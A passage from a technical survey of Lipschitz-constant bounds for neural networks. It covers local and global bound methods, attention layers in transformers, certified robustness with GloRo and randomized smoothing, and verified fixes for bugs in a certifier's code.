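The bounds on individual entries can also prove that the output always rises with a given input, which is true if the partial derivative stays positive while that input varies over its whole range. On a network that predicts whether a person's income is high, Shi and colleagues proved this for weekly working hours in 98 of 100 test cases, and for years of education in 58. With RecurJac's bounds, the counts were 95 and 55.

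### How the bounds loosen as the ball grows

A larger ball leaves the slopes of more units undetermined, so every method has to allow more combinations of slopes. Shi and colleagues measured the effect on a three-layer network with 16 inputs and 64 units per hidden layer. The columns give the radius of the L∞ ball.

| Method | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LipMIP (exact) | 15.49 | 15.71 | unfinished | unfinished |
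| Linear bounds, with branching | 15.49 | 15.82 | 16.30 | 32.70 |
| Linear bounds | 15.49 | 16.00 | 17.45 | 40.34 |
| RecurJac | 15.49 | 16.17 | 20.25 | 65.28 |
| LipBaB, stopped after a minute | 15.49 | 17.13 | 30.59 | 56.03 |
| LipSDP, converted from L2 | 27.27 | 27.27 | 27.27 | 27.27 |
| Product bound | 33.02 | 33.02 | 33.02 | 33.02 |

At radius 0.01 all the local methods are exact to two decimals. At radius 0.2 the converted LipSDP bound of 27.27, which holds for all inputs, is the smallest in the table. RecurJac's bound is therefore at least 2.4 times the true constant. Since every entry is a valid upper bound, we can compute a local and a global bound and keep the smaller one.

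The last row may be a product of spectral norms multiplied by √d, which Jordan and Dimakis used in their own comparison. RecurJac's L∞ bound can be higher than that, but it can't exceed the product of the layers' L∞ norms, so the row is probably not the L∞ product. RecurJac never uses a slope above 1, so its bound is at most K3, the sum over paths with absolute weights, and K3 is at most the L∞ product.

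Depth has a similar effect. At radius 0.1, with 32 units per layer, all these local methods gave values between 15.4 and 16.0 for a two-layer network. For an eight-layer network, RecurJac gave 195 and linear bounds gave 35.6, which branching lowered to 30.3.

A local bound stops growing once the ball is so large that no unit is known to stay active or inactive throughout it. The bound then holds for all inputs. In the experiments of Zhang and colleagues, this limiting value was still orders of magnitude smaller than the product bound.

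Their paper also gives a way to waste less of the local information when we only need to compare inputs with the centre of the ball. Let L(t) be the local constant on the ball of radius t. On the way from the centre to a point at distance R, each small step happens at some distance t from the centre, where the network can't stretch by more than L(t). The output therefore changes by at most

∫₀ᴿ L(t) dt

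which is never larger than R · L(R). For the small network around (−3, 0), the L∞ constant is 0 up to radius 1 and 3 beyond it. At radius 2, multiplying the constant by the radius gives 6, while the integral gives 3. The output really does change by 3, at the point (−1, 2). In practice, we can divide the ball into thin shells and use the constant at each shell's outer edge.

### Local slope ranges in a semidefinite program

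The methods above work best for L∞. For the L2 constant, *ECLipsE-Gen-Local* adds local information to ECLipsE, which processes the network one layer at a time. At each layer, ECLipsE measures the difference v between the activations for two inputs by vᵀMv, which never exceeds the squared distance between the inputs. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the pre-activation of a unit with incoming weights w, written as a row, then changes by at most √(wM⁻¹wᵀ) times the distance between the inputs.

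At each layer, the algorithm takes these steps:

1. It evaluates every unit's input at the centre of the ball, which is where the biases come in.
2. It adds and subtracts the ball's radius times √(wM⁻¹wᵀ) to get a range.
3. It finds the smallest and largest slope of the activation function over that range.
4. It uses these slopes to choose the layer's weights in the SDP and compute the next M.

For the small network on an L2 ball of radius 0.5 around (3, 1), M starts as the identity. The first unit's range is 5 ± 1.12 and the second's is 2 ± 0.71. Both ranges are positive, so both slopes are 1 and the hidden layer is linear. The algorithm then merges it with the output layer, and the bound equals the exact local constant, √5.

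The most accurate variant solves a small SDP for each layer with one weight per unit. A faster variant uses one weight per layer, and a third replaces the SDP with a formula. The 2025 paper tested all three on a random network with 30 layers of 128 leaky ReLU units (slope 0.01 for negative inputs). The product bound was about 3 × 10¹⁰, while the gradient norm at the centre of the ball, which is a lower bound on the local constant, was 0.0015. As the radius shrank from 5 to 1/3,125, all three variants tightened by many orders of magnitude. The most accurate one dropped sharply at radius 1/25, and the one with a single weight per layer at 1/125. Both approached the gradient norm at the centre, so they were nearly exact on the smallest balls.

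On a random 40-layer network and a ball of radius 1, the most accurate variant gave a bound more than 10⁷ times smaller than LipSDP applied to pieces of the network. This is mostly because LipSDP's bound covers all inputs, while the local bound covers only the ball, and the network was probably very flat near the chosen input. For large regions, the paper recommends global methods, since the local bound is only slightly tighter and takes longer to compute.

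The paper's general rule for the slopes in step 3 is correct, but its formula for tanh is wrong when the input range includes zero. For inputs between −1 and 1, the formula gives a largest slope of 0.42, although tanh has slope 1 at zero. A bound that used 0.42 could fall below the true constant. The leaky ReLU experiment doesn't depend on this formula.

### Sampling and CLEVER

The largest gradient norm over points sampled from the ball is only a lower bound on the local constant. With hundreds of input dimensions, the steepest region may occupy such a small share of the ball that random points almost never land in it.

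CLEVER, a robustness score that Weng and several of the same co-authors introduced in 2018, tries to correct for this. It draws many batches of points and records the largest gradient norm in each batch. It then fits an extreme-value distribution, which describes the maxima of large samples, to these values. The upper end of the fitted distribution is its estimate of the constant, and it can exceed every sampled value. Weng and colleagues say the estimate comes without a certificate, and Zhang and colleagues warn that it can still be too low.

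Estimating the constant from sampled slopes can fail badly when a function has a narrow ramp. The function ReLU(1000x) − ReLU(1000x − 1) rises from 0 to 1 between x = 0 and x = 0.001 and is flat everywhere else, so its Lipschitz constant is 1,000. A random point between −1 and 1 lands on the ramp with probability 1 in 2,000. With 1,000 random points, there is about a 61% chance that every sampled slope is 0, in which case no distribution fitted to the slopes can reveal the ramp.

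In 2018, Ian Goodfellow pointed out that CLEVER overestimates how large a step a model can withstand when the model has gradient masking, meaning that its gradients are near zero at almost every input but a small step can still change its answer. Later that year, the team that developed CLEVER proposed an extension for models that first pass the input through a non-differentiable operation, such as rounding the pixel values. The extension replaces that operation with a smooth approximation when computing gradients. This addresses one source of masking, but CLEVER's sample can still miss a steep ramp inside the network itself.

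### Errors measured against exact constants

Most comparisons between these methods can only show which bound is smaller. Jordan and Dimakis used LipMIP's exact values to measure each method's error on small networks. They tested their handwritten-digit networks over L∞ balls of size 0.1, and networks trained on synthetic data over the whole unit cube. The table gives average errors relative to the exact constant, with average times in brackets.

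| Method | Result | Digits, small ball | Synthetic, unit cube |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest sampled gradient | lower bound | −42% (0.3 s) | −33% (0.3 s) |
| CLEVER | estimate | −37% (21 s) | +28% (1.8 s) |
| LipMIP | exact | 0% (69 s) | 0% (39 s) |
| LipMIP's linear relaxation | upper bound | +39% (0.2 s) | +362% (0.03 s) |
| Fast-Lip | upper bound | +63% (0.002 s) | +388% (0.001 s) |
| LipSDP | upper bound | +114% (21 s) | +39% (2.7 s) |
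| SeqLip | estimate | +120% (0.02 s) | +99% (0.02 s) |
| Product of layer norms, times √d | upper bound | +213% (under 1 ms) | +997% (under 1 ms) |

On the small ball, Fast-Lip came within 63% of the exact constant in 0.002 seconds. On the unit cube, its bound was nearly five times the exact constant, and LipSDP, which does not take the region into account, was far more accurate. The ranking of local and global methods reversed between the two regions, as it did when Shi and colleagues enlarged the ball.

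CLEVER's estimates were too low on the digit networks and too high on the synthetic ones, so a fixed safety factor chosen from one of these experiments can't correct its error. On the digit networks, CLEVER took about 60 times as long as plain sampling and was only five percentage points closer.

These networks have only 60 or 70 hidden units, and the comparison doesn't include RecurJac or the later linear bounds. Jordan and Dimakis also tracked the estimates while a network trained on synthetic data, and the absolute errors grew as training went on. The estimates may therefore be less accurate on a trained network than tests on the untrained one suggest.

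## Attention layers and transformers

Fully connected, convolutional and pooling layers all have finite Lipschitz constants. The standard attention layer has none, because it multiplies its input by itself.

Attention is the central component of the transformer, the type of network behind most current language models. A transformer takes a sequence of n tokens (words, parts of words or image patches) and represents each one as a vector. Attention layers mix information between tokens, and small feed-forward networks between these layers, called MLPs, process each token separately.

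### Dot-product attention

For tokens x₁, …, xₙ, an attention layer takes these steps:

1. It multiplies each token by three weight matrices to get a query qᵢ = W_Q xᵢ, a key kᵢ = W_K xᵢ and a value vᵢ = W_V xᵢ.
2. It gives each pair of tokens a score, the dot product qᵢ · kⱼ divided by the square root of the query's number of entries. The score equals xᵢᵀAxⱼ, where A combines W_Q, W_K and the division.
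3. The softmax function turns token i's scores into weights Pᵢⱼ, which are proportional to e raised to the score and add up to 1.
4. Output i is the weighted average Pᵢ₁v₁ + … + Pᵢₙvₙ.

Most transformers run several of these computations, called heads, in parallel and combine the results with another matrix.

Take three tokens with a single entry each, t, r and −r, and set all the weights to 1. The first output is then

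(t·e^(t²) + r·e^(tr) − r·e^(−tr)) / (e^(t²) + e^(tr) + e^(−tr))

At t = 0 every token has weight 1/3 and the output is 0. The slope with respect to t there is (1 + 2r²)/3, which is 1 for r = 1, 67 for r = 10 and 6,667 for r = 100. With r = 10, raising t from 0 to 0.1 raises the output from 0 to 5.76. The increase shifts weight from −r to r, which moves the average more when these tokens are farther apart.

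No finite Lipschitz constant holds for every r in the L1, L2 or L∞ norm, because a change in one input entry has the same size in all three norms, and the output change is at least as large as the change in the output's first entry. In *The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention*, Kim, Papamakarios and Mnih prove the general result for every Lp norm and any nonzero weight matrices, and show that adding biases to the queries and keys doesn't make the constant finite.

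An attention layer's slope grows because the tokens appear in both the scores and the values. Yudin, Kudriashov and colleagues (2025) prove in *Pay Attention to Attention Distribution* that the softmax alone has an L2 Lipschitz constant of only 1/2.

### What layer normalization changes

Transformers usually normalize tokens before they reach an attention layer. Layer normalization (LayerNorm) subtracts the mean of a token's entries, divides by their standard deviation, and applies a learned scale and shift to each entry. The result has bounded length, however large the original token was. With a scale of 1 and no shift, a normalized token with 768 entries has length at most √768 ≈ 27.7. The attention layer therefore receives only tokens from a bounded region, where its Lipschitz constant is finite.

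LayerNorm has its own Lipschitz constant, which depends on ε, the small number that software adds to the variance to avoid dividing by zero. When the learned scale is 1, the exact L2 constant is 1/√ε, or 316 for the common choice ε = 10⁻⁵. LayerNorm stretches small changes with mean zero by this factor at a token whose entries are all equal. For L∞, Kim and colleagues prove an upper bound of about d/√ε for tokens with d entries, or 243,000 when d = 768, and call it loose. LayerNorm followed by attention thus has a finite global constant if ε is positive, but the constant may be very large.

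*How Smooth Is Attention?* (Castin, Ablin and Peyré, 2023) proposes a simple bound for attention with RMSNorm, a variant of layer normalization that rescales each token to a fixed length without subtracting the mean. It moves the scale into the attention weights and applies the paper's attention bound to tokens of length 1. The resulting bound omits the normalization step, which stretches a token of length 0.01 to length 1 and can multiply changes to that token by 100.

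*On the Regularity of Attention* (2021) suggests projecting tokens onto a ball of fixed radius instead. This seems preferable for an L2 guarantee because the projection has Lipschitz constant 1 and leaves tokens already inside the ball unchanged.

### Bounds for tokens in a ball

Suppose every token has Euclidean length at most r. If the tokens change by small amounts ε₁, …, εₙ, three effects change the outputs, leaving W_V aside for the moment:

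- Each output averages the changes εⱼ. If all n tokens put their full weight on the same token, moving that token by 1 moves all n outputs by 1, so the L2 length of the change can grow by a factor of √n.
- Token i's own change alters its scores. This contributes a factor of at most r²‖A‖, where ‖A‖ is the spectral norm.
- The other tokens' changes also alter its scores, which contributes at most √n · r²‖A‖.

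Adding these up and multiplying by the spectral norm of W_V gives

L2 constant ≤ ‖W_V‖ · √n · (1 + 2r²‖A‖)

Yudin and colleagues give this bound, which is smaller than an earlier one by Castin and colleagues by a factor of about √3 when r is large. To bound attention with several heads, we can multiply each head's bound by the norm of its output matrix and add the results.

The factor √n comes from the choice of norm. If we instead measure a sequence by the largest norm among its tokens, a similar argument gives the bound ‖W_V‖(1 + 2r²‖A‖) for any number of tokens.

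In L2, the √n factor can't be avoided at realistic sequence lengths. Castin and colleagues prove that when W_V is the identity, the Lipschitz constant is at least √(n − 1)/2 for every n up to 1 + e^(2r²γ), where γ depends on the eigenvalues of A. For the language models BERT and GPT-2, r²γ is between about 100 and 1,000, so the result covers any sequence a computer could store. The upper bound ‖W_V‖(1 + 3r²‖A‖)e^(2r²‖A‖) doesn't depend on n, but it is about 10⁸⁹ times ‖W_V‖ when r²‖A‖ = 100. Similar results hold for masked attention, in which each token uses only itself and earlier tokens, as in models that generate text.

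Castin and colleagues computed the Jacobian norm of BERT's attention layers on passages of 2 to 100 tokens from *Alice in Wonderland*. The norm grew roughly like n^(1/4), where n is the number of tokens. It grew faster, like √n, on sequences they built to be difficult, with one token far out in some direction and all the others together at another point on the same line. In pretrained GPT-2, growth on real text could be even faster than √n, apparently because the token vectors in longer passages also had larger norms.

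Yudin and colleagues replace the worst-case softmax slope with one that depends on the attention weights. If p₁ and p₂ are a token's two largest weights, the norm of the softmax's Jacobian is at most p₁(1 − p₁ + p₂). This is 1/2 when two tokens share all the weight equally, 1/n when the weight is spread evenly over n tokens, and 0 when one token has all of it. On a large vision transformer with 196 tokens per image, their attention bound was lower than the earlier ones across all heads and layers. However, the bound holds only at the input where it is computed, so certifying a ball of inputs would require its largest value over that ball.

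### L2-distance attention

Kim and colleagues make attention Lipschitz by replacing the dot product with the negative squared distance between query and key, −‖qᵢ − kⱼ‖², again divided by a constant. The queries and keys must use the same weight matrix. Each token is then at distance zero from itself, so its largest attention weight is always on itself, and distant tokens get almost none.

In the three-token example, the slope at t = 0 stops growing:

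| r | Dot-product attention | L2-distance attention |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.42 |
| 10 | 67 | 1.00 |
| 100 | 6,667 | 1.00 |

The bound still depends on the number of tokens. One distant token has little influence, but n − 1 tokens at the same squared distance c have a combined weight proportional to (n − 1)e^(−c), which becomes small only when c exceeds about log n. The largest possible weighted average of the squared distances is the solution m of m·e^(m+1) = n − 1, which is about 4.4 for 1,024 tokens and 10.5 for a million.

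With fixed weights, Kim and colleagues' upper bound grows like log n for L∞ and like √n · log n for L2. They also cite a bound for L1 from *A Mathematical Theory of Attention* (2020) that grows like √(d log n). They searched numerically for inputs with a large Jacobian norm. The norms they found grew at nearly the same rate as the bound in L∞, but only like log n in L2, so either the factor √n in the L2 bound is unnecessary or the search missed the worst inputs.

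The table shows the loss of accuracy in transformers trained to predict the next character of text from the Penn Treebank, a standard collection. It gives the best test loss (lower is better) at a fixed learning rate. In the last column, each attention layer is divided by its L∞ bound, so its Lipschitz constant in that norm is at most 1.

| Layers | Dot-product | L2-distance | L2-distance, divided by bound |
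|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.061 | 1.168 | 1.246 |
| 6 | 1.021 | 1.023 | 1.103 |
| 10 | 1.025 | 1.019 | 1.072 |
| 14 | failed | 1.018 | 1.039 |
| 18 | failed | 1.034 | 1.031 |

The Lipschitz versions need more layers to reach a similar loss, but they train stably at depths where dot-product attention fails. The division was meant to make each attention layer and its skip connection invertible, so the experiment doesn't give a Lipschitz constant for the whole transformer.

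### Cosine-similarity attention

Xianbiao Qi and co-authors introduced LipsFormer, a vision transformer, in 2023. It scales queries, keys and values to length at most 1. Each attention score is then τ times the cosine of the angle between query and key, so it stays between −τ and τ. LipsFormer also replaces LayerNorm with CenterNorm, which subtracts the mean but doesn't divide by the standard deviation.

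Scaling to length 1 has the same weakness as LayerNorm. The formula x/√(‖x‖² + ε) has slope 1/√ε at zero, so with ε = 10⁻⁶ it turns a vector of length 0.001 into one of length 0.71. LipsFormer's L2 bound for one attention layer is dominated by the term

2N(N − 1) · τ · ‖W_K‖ / √ε

With N = 128, τ = 12, ε = 10⁻⁶ and ‖W_K‖ = 1, this is about 390 million. Newhouse, Hess and colleagues (2025) point out in *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds* that LipsFormer's published code sets ε to zero, in which case there may be no finite bound.

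### Enforcing a bound during training

Newhouse and colleagues trained language models with a limit on every weight matrix and without LayerNorm or other activation normalization. They measured a token by its root-mean-square (RMS) size, which is its Euclidean length divided by the square root of its number of entries. The size of a sequence is the RMS size of its largest token. The matching norm for a weight matrix is its spectral norm times √(inputs/outputs).

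To keep skip connections from doubling the bound at every block, they use a weighted average instead of a sum:

(1 − 1/m) · x + (1/m) · block(x)

where m is the number of skip connections in the network. If every block has constant 1, so does the whole stack. If every block has constant c > 1, the total is at most (1 + (c − 1)/m)^m, which is less than e^(c−1) at any depth.

For attention, they divide the scores by the number of entries in a query, not by its square root. The constant with respect to queries, keys and values is then at most

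max(1, ‖v‖ · max(‖q‖, ‖k‖))

where each norm is the largest RMS size over the tokens. The proof adds two effects. Changes in the values pass through a weighted average, which can't enlarge them, and changes in the queries and keys alter the weights by a total of at most ‖Δq‖‖k‖ + ‖q‖‖Δk‖. The number of tokens doesn't appear. A further factor of 1/3 compensates for each token feeding into all three inputs.

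This bound requires an upper limit on the size of the activations, so the algorithm makes two passes through the network. The first uses the weight norms to bound the activations at every layer, and the second combines the blocks' constants using the skip-connection rule.

After every training step, the method brings the weights back under a cap σ. One option, spectral normalization, scales down the whole matrix. Another, the spectral soft cap, applies x − αx³ and then x + αx³ to each singular value. With α = 0.1, a singular value of 1 shrinks to 0.973, while one of 0.1 hardly changes. This can be done with matrix multiplications alone, without computing the singular values. The Muon training algorithm limits the spectral norm of each update, so α can be chosen to keep the matrix under the cap.

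On Shakespeare's text, a model with about 2 million parameters and a constant below 2 predicted 60% of characters correctly. Its loss was 1.29, compared with 1.47 for a public baseline that may not have been tuned carefully. Internet text was much harder. These are results for models with 145 million parameters:

| Model | Weight cap | Next-token accuracy | Loss | Upper bound on constant | Largest activation |
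|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary transformer | none | 39.4% | 3.28 | none | 148,480 |
| LipsFormer | none | 30.1% | 4.13 | 10¹³⁰ | 61 |
| Enforced bound | 1 | 21.2% | 5.05 | 10 | 14 |
| Enforced bound | 8 | 36.5% | 3.57 | 10¹¹⁰ | 292 |
| Enforced bound | 16 | 39.5% | 3.28 | 10²⁶⁴ | 160 |

Matching the ordinary transformer took four times as much training text and raised the bound to 10²⁶⁴. The attention bound multiplies two activation sizes. When the cap is above 1, the guaranteed limit on those sizes grows from layer to layer, so the constant compounds quickly. LipsFormer's figure is for L2, and it may be too low because Newhouse and colleagues set N to the head dimension, 128. The formula suggests that N is the number of tokens, which is usually larger than 128 in language models.

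The largest activation in the last model was only 160, which Newhouse and colleagues take as a sign that 10²⁶⁴ is far from the true constant. That seems likely, but the evidence is indirect, because activations measure how large the outputs are, not how fast they change.

The small constants also need a correction. The method divides GELU by its steepest slope, 1.1289, to give it a Lipschitz constant of 1, but the formula for the MLP blocks then divides by 1.1289 again. Without this second division, the bound of 10 would be a few per cent higher.

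### What Lipschitz transformers can approximate

The low accuracy at small constants might mean that Lipschitz transformers can't represent enough functions. Furuya, Murari and Schönlieb (2026), in *Approximation Theory for Lipschitz Continuous Transformers*, prove a result in the other direction. Their attention layer takes one token x, the query, and a set of context tokens y₁, …, yₙ, and computes

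x − η · (weighted average of Ayⱼ)

with softmax weights based on the scores x · Ayⱼ. This is one step of gradient descent on a convex function of x. The Jacobian with respect to x is I − ηC, where C is the covariance matrix of the vectors Ayⱼ under the softmax weights. The eigenvalues of C lie between 0 and the largest ‖Ayⱼ‖², so if η is at most 2 divided by that number, the eigenvalues of the Jacobian lie between −1 and 1. For a fixed context, the layer therefore has L2 constant at most 1 with respect to the query. The MLP layers use the same idea.

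Furuya and colleagues show that, on a bounded region, transformers built from these layers can approximate any single-output function with a Lipschitz constant of at most 1 in the query and a given finite constant in the context. The result doesn't depend on the number of tokens. It doesn't show that training will find these approximations. Next-token prediction may also need a larger constant, because adding a single "not" should sometimes change the answer completely.

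### Language models and discrete tokens

Lipschitz bounds are still far too large to give a useful guarantee for a language model. With r²‖A‖ = 100, ‖W_V‖ = 1 and 100 tokens, the L2 bound for one attention head is about 2,000, and multiplying the bounds for twelve such layers gives about 10⁴⁰. Meyer, Michelessa and colleagues (2025) point out in *Memory Limitations of Prompt Tuning in Transformers* that the set of possible inputs is finite and therefore bounded, so the lack of a global Lipschitz constant is not a real obstacle.

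Even a Lipschitz constant of 10 gives a weak guarantee, because the smallest possible edit replaces a whole token. In the 10-Lipschitz model, two perpendicular embeddings of RMS size 1 are 1.41 apart, so swapping one for the other may change the output by up to 14.1. The model's outputs have RMS size at most about 8, so no two of them can differ by more than about 16 in any case. A single score can also change by much more than the RMS change, which averages over the scores for every token in the vocabulary. With a vocabulary of 50,000, it can change by up to 224 times as much.

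For single-token edits, one can test every case. A 100-token text with a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens has about 5 million possible replacements. For two-token edits the number is about 10¹³, so a bound on the change in output would be much more valuable there.

Inserting or deleting a token changes the length of the sequence, and the usual norms can't compare sequences of different lengths. *A Mathematical Theory of Attention* and *On the Regularity of Attention* instead use the Wasserstein distance, which treats each sequence as a cloud of points and measures how far the points of one cloud must move to match the other. Their bounds for an attention layer therefore cover insertions and deletions.

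Vision transformers take continuous inputs, which suit Lipschitz bounds better than discrete ones. But Brau and colleagues know of no transformer with certified radii comparable to those of convolutional networks. They consider Lipschitz transformers better suited to stabilizing training than to certification.

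## Guarantees for classifiers when the input is perturbed

If a network that predicts a number has Lipschitz constant L, changing the input by at most ε changes the output by at most Lε. For example, the network ReLU(x₁ + 2x₂) + ReLU(x₁ − x₂) has an L∞ constant of 3 and returns 7 at the input (3, 1). If x₁ and x₂ are measurements that may each be off by up to 0.1, the output for the true input lies between 6.7 and 7.3.

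A classifier's predicted class jumps at the boundary between two classes, so it can't be a Lipschitz function of the input unless it is constant, as Brau and colleagues point out. But the scores that determine the class can be Lipschitz, and the class changes only when one score overtakes another.

### From the margin to a certified radius

Suppose the highest score exceeds the second highest by a margin m. For a rival class to tie, the highest score must fall by a and the rival's score must rise by b, with a + b at least m. The Lp norm of the output change is then at least (aᵖ + bᵖ)^(1/p), which is smallest when both scores move by m/2. That minimum is m for L1, m/√2 for L2 and m/2 for L∞.

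An input change of size δ moves the output by at most Lδ, so the class can't change while Lδ is below this minimum. The certified radius is therefore

m / (L · 2^(1/q)), where 1/p + 1/q = 1

and L measures both input and output in the Lp norm. The factor 2^(1/q) is 1 for L1, √2 for L2 and 2 for L∞. With a margin of 3 and an L2 constant of 2, the radius is 3/(2√2) ≈ 1.06.

*Preventing Gradient Attenuation in Lipschitz Constrained Convolutional Networks* (2019) contains a full proof of the formula for every Lp norm. The formula can't be improved if we know only the Lipschitz constant L and the margin m. *Rethinking Lipschitz Neural Networks and Certified Robustness* (2022) points out that, for some function with constant L, the winning score falls by m/2 and the rival's rises by m/2 at exactly the distance the formula gives. The two scores may therefore tie at that distance, so the guarantee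 covers only smaller changes.

A radius in one norm implies a radius in the others, but sometimes a very small one. Results for CIFAR-10 often use an L2 radius of 36/255, where 1/255 is one brightness level. Each image has 3,072 entries, so changing every entry by t gives an L2 distance of √3072 · t, or about 55t. The guaranteed L∞ radius is therefore only about 0.65/255, so the certificate doesn't cover brightening the whole image by one level. The L1 radius is at least 36/255, because a vector's L2 norm never exceeds its L1 norm. One entry can therefore change by 36 levels if the others stay fixed.

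### Bounding score differences directly

The formula assumes that the highest score falls while the second-highest score rises, both as fast as L allows. In a real network, the two scores may mostly rise and fall together. For example, the scores 10x₁ + x₂ and 10x₁ − x₂ equal 3 and −3 at the input (0, 3). The L2 constant of the pair is √200 ≈ 14.1, and the margin is 6, so the certified radius is 6/(14.1 · √2) = 0.3. But the difference between the scores is 2x₂, which has a Lipschitz constant of 2. Dividing the margin by this constant gives a radius of 3, the exact distance to the decision boundary.

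If L_jk is the Lipschitz constant of the difference between scores j and k, the predicted class can't change from j to k when the input moves less than (score j − score k)/L_jk. The certified radius is the smallest of these distances over all other classes k. It is never smaller than the radius from the general formula, because L_jk is at most 2^(1/q) · L. The class with the second-highest score doesn't always set the certified radius. For example, a class 2 points behind with a constant of 1 allows a radius of 2, but a class 3 points behind with a constant of 3 allows a radius of only 1.

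Refining the L2 product bound for each pair of classes takes almost no extra computation. Tobler, Syeda and Murray (2025), in *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)*, multiply the spectral norms of all layers except the last by the Euclidean length of the difference between the two classes' rows in the last weight matrix.

### Local constants and the size of the ball

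A local Lipschitz constant can give a larger certified radius than a global one, but only within the ball where it holds. *Formal Guarantees on the Robustness of a Classifier against Adversarial Manipulation* (Hein and Andriushchenko, 2017) bounds the constants of the score differences inside a ball of radius R around the input. Dividing each score gap by its constant and taking the smallest result gives a distance r, and the certified radius is the smaller of r and R. It cannot exceed R because the network may be much steeper outside the ball. A larger R raises this limit but may also raise the constants, so the paper uses whichever R gives the largest certified radius.

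Suppose an alarm goes off when the small network's output exceeds 1. At (−3, 0) the output is 0, which is 1 below the threshold, so the global L∞ constant of 3 gives a certified radius of 1/3. Within an L∞ distance of 1 the local constant is 0, which puts no limit on r, so the certified radius is R = 1. For any larger ball the local constant is 3, and the certified radius is again 1/3. Integrating the local constant outwards from the centre, as Zhang and colleagues do, gives a radius of 4/3, which is exact because the alarm goes off just beyond that distance.

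Hein and Andriushchenko state their theorem for smooth classifiers, but the same argument works for ReLU networks because the kinks don't affect the Lipschitz constant. They also note that, for images, the maximum slope only needs to be taken over the part of the ball where pixel values are valid. On networks with one hidden layer, their local bounds were up to eight times smaller than global ones. They argue that global constants are unsuitable in principle because an ideal robust classifier is nearly flat within each class and steep only at the transitions between classes, and those steep parts determine its global constant.

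### GloRo: a network that can abstain

Leino, Wang and Fredrikson (2021), in *Globally-Robust Neural Networks*, nevertheless built a classifier, GloRo, around a global constant. GloRo adds one output to the network, which stands for "not certified". If j is the winning class and K_i is an upper bound on the Lipschitz constant of score i, the extra output is the largest value of

score i + (K_i + K_j) · ε

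over all other classes i. This is the rival's score after the worst possible change of size ε, with the winner's possible loss added on. If the extra output is the highest, the network abstains. Otherwise, no change of size up to ε can alter the class.

For scores of 5, 2 and 1 with every K equal to 1, the extra output at ε = 1 is 2 + 2 = 4, which is below 5, so the network predicts the first class. At ε = 2 it is 2 + 4 = 6, which is above 5, so the network abstains. Leino and colleagues also give a tighter version that replaces K_i + K_j with the Lipschitz constant of the difference between the two scores. In both versions, the constants need to be computed only once for the whole network, so certifying a prediction takes hardly any longer than making it.

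If the network uses ε/2 instead of ε, any two inputs at most ε apart get the same class unless the network abstains on one of them. The proof uses their midpoint, which is within ε/2 of both. If the network abstains on neither input, both must have the same class as the midpoint.

Training counts the extra class as always wrong, so an ordinary loss function rewards networks that are both accurate and certifiable. In reply to the argument for local constants, Leino and colleagues prove that if local constants certify a classifier's predictions on a finite set of points, another classifier makes the same predictions there and has a global constant that certifies them all. The second classifier's score grows steadily with distance from the decision boundary, so no part of it is needlessly steep. The theorem doesn't show that training can find such a classifier, or that a computed upper bound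 will be close to its true constant. But GloRo correctly classified and certified 63% of MNIST test images at an L2 radius of 1.58, more than any earlier method, so a global bound can evidently be useful after suitable training.

*Relaxing Local Robustness* (2021) adapts GloRo to certify that the set of the k highest-scoring classes stays the same. With k = 2, an input whose top two scores are nearly tied can still be certified to keep the same top two classes.

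### Randomized smoothing as a Lipschitz guarantee

Randomized smoothing certifies predictions without any bound on the network's own Lipschitz constant. It adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to many copies of the input, classifies each copy and returns the most common class. The certificate applies to this majority vote, not to the original network.

Let p_A be the probability that the network assigns class A to a copy of the input with independent Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ added to each coordinate. This probability changes smoothly with the input, even if the network's own predictions jump. Let Φ be the standard normal cumulative distribution function. Then, for any network, Φ⁻¹(p_A) as a function of the input has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1/σ in the L2 norm.

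A classifier with a flat boundary shows where the slope 1/σ comes from. If an input lies at distance t from the boundary, on the side of class A, a copy with added Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ stays on that side with probability Φ(t/σ). Applying Φ⁻¹ to this probability gives t/σ, which is linear in t with slope 1/σ, and no other classifier gives a steeper slope.

If B is the second most likely class, the difference Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B) has a constant of at most 2/σ. Dividing the difference by this constant gives the certified radius

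(σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

which Brau and colleagues identify as the formula that Cohen and co-authors published in 2019. With σ = 0.5, p_A = 0.9 and p_B = 0.1, the radius is about 0.64. Using the probabilities themselves as scores would give only about 0.50, and never more than 0.63 however confident the vote, because probabilities can't exceed 1.

The certificate is probabilistic because nobody can compute p_A exactly for a large network. Software estimates it from a finite number of noisy copies of the input, and there is a small chance that the sample is misleading and the certificate is false. If all of 1,000 copies get class A, then p_A is at least 0.9931 with 99.9% confidence, which gives a radius of 1.23 for σ = 0.5. If all of 100,000 copies get class A, the radius at the same confidence is 1.91, so a hundred times more computation increases the radius by only about half.

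### Errors in a certifier's code

A deterministic certificate can also be false if the software that computes it has a bug. Tobler and colleagues found three ways to make the published GloRo code certify predictions that weren't robust.

The most damaging bug was in power iteration, the method GloRo uses to compute spectral norms. Each round should end by rescaling the vector to length 1, but the code divided the vector by its length plus 10⁻⁹ to avoid dividing by zero. This makes no difference for ordinary weights, but for very small weights the vector shrinks in every round and the computed norm is too low. For a layer with a single weight of 10⁻⁵, the code returned about 9.4 × 10⁻⁶.

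An attacker can exploit this without changing what the network does. Tobler and colleagues trained an ordinary MNIST classifier, then repeatedly halved the weights of the second-to-last layer and doubled those of the last. The GloRo code reported that 98.42% of test images were correctly classified and certified at an L2 radius of 1.58. Attacks within that distance fooled the model on 8,682 certified images out of the 10,000 in the test set, so the true share of robust predictions was at most about 13%.

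The second bug was in how the code handled ties. When comparing the winning class with its rivals, it excluded every score equal to the highest instead of only the winner's. If all scores were equal, no rivals were left and the code certified the prediction at any radius. An attacker who knows the weights can search for such an input. The third problem was rounding, which made the computed Lipschitz constant exactly 0 for a network with extremely small weights, so the code certified everything.

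Tobler and colleagues wrote a replacement in Dafny, a programming language with a tool that checks proofs about the code. Their proof covers the Lipschitz bounds and the comparison of scores, and takes a few standard facts, such as the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, as given. The program calculates with exact fractions, shortens long ones, and adds the resulting error to the bound. It uses Gram iteration because power iteration approaches the norm from below, so stopping it early can give a bound that is too small.

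On three models trained with GloRo's method, the verified program certified 0.02 to 0.30 percentage points fewer test images than the original code, so the original results for honestly trained models were nearly right. The bugs matter most when someone downloads a model from a stranger or when an attacker can choose the inputs.

### Rounding inside the network

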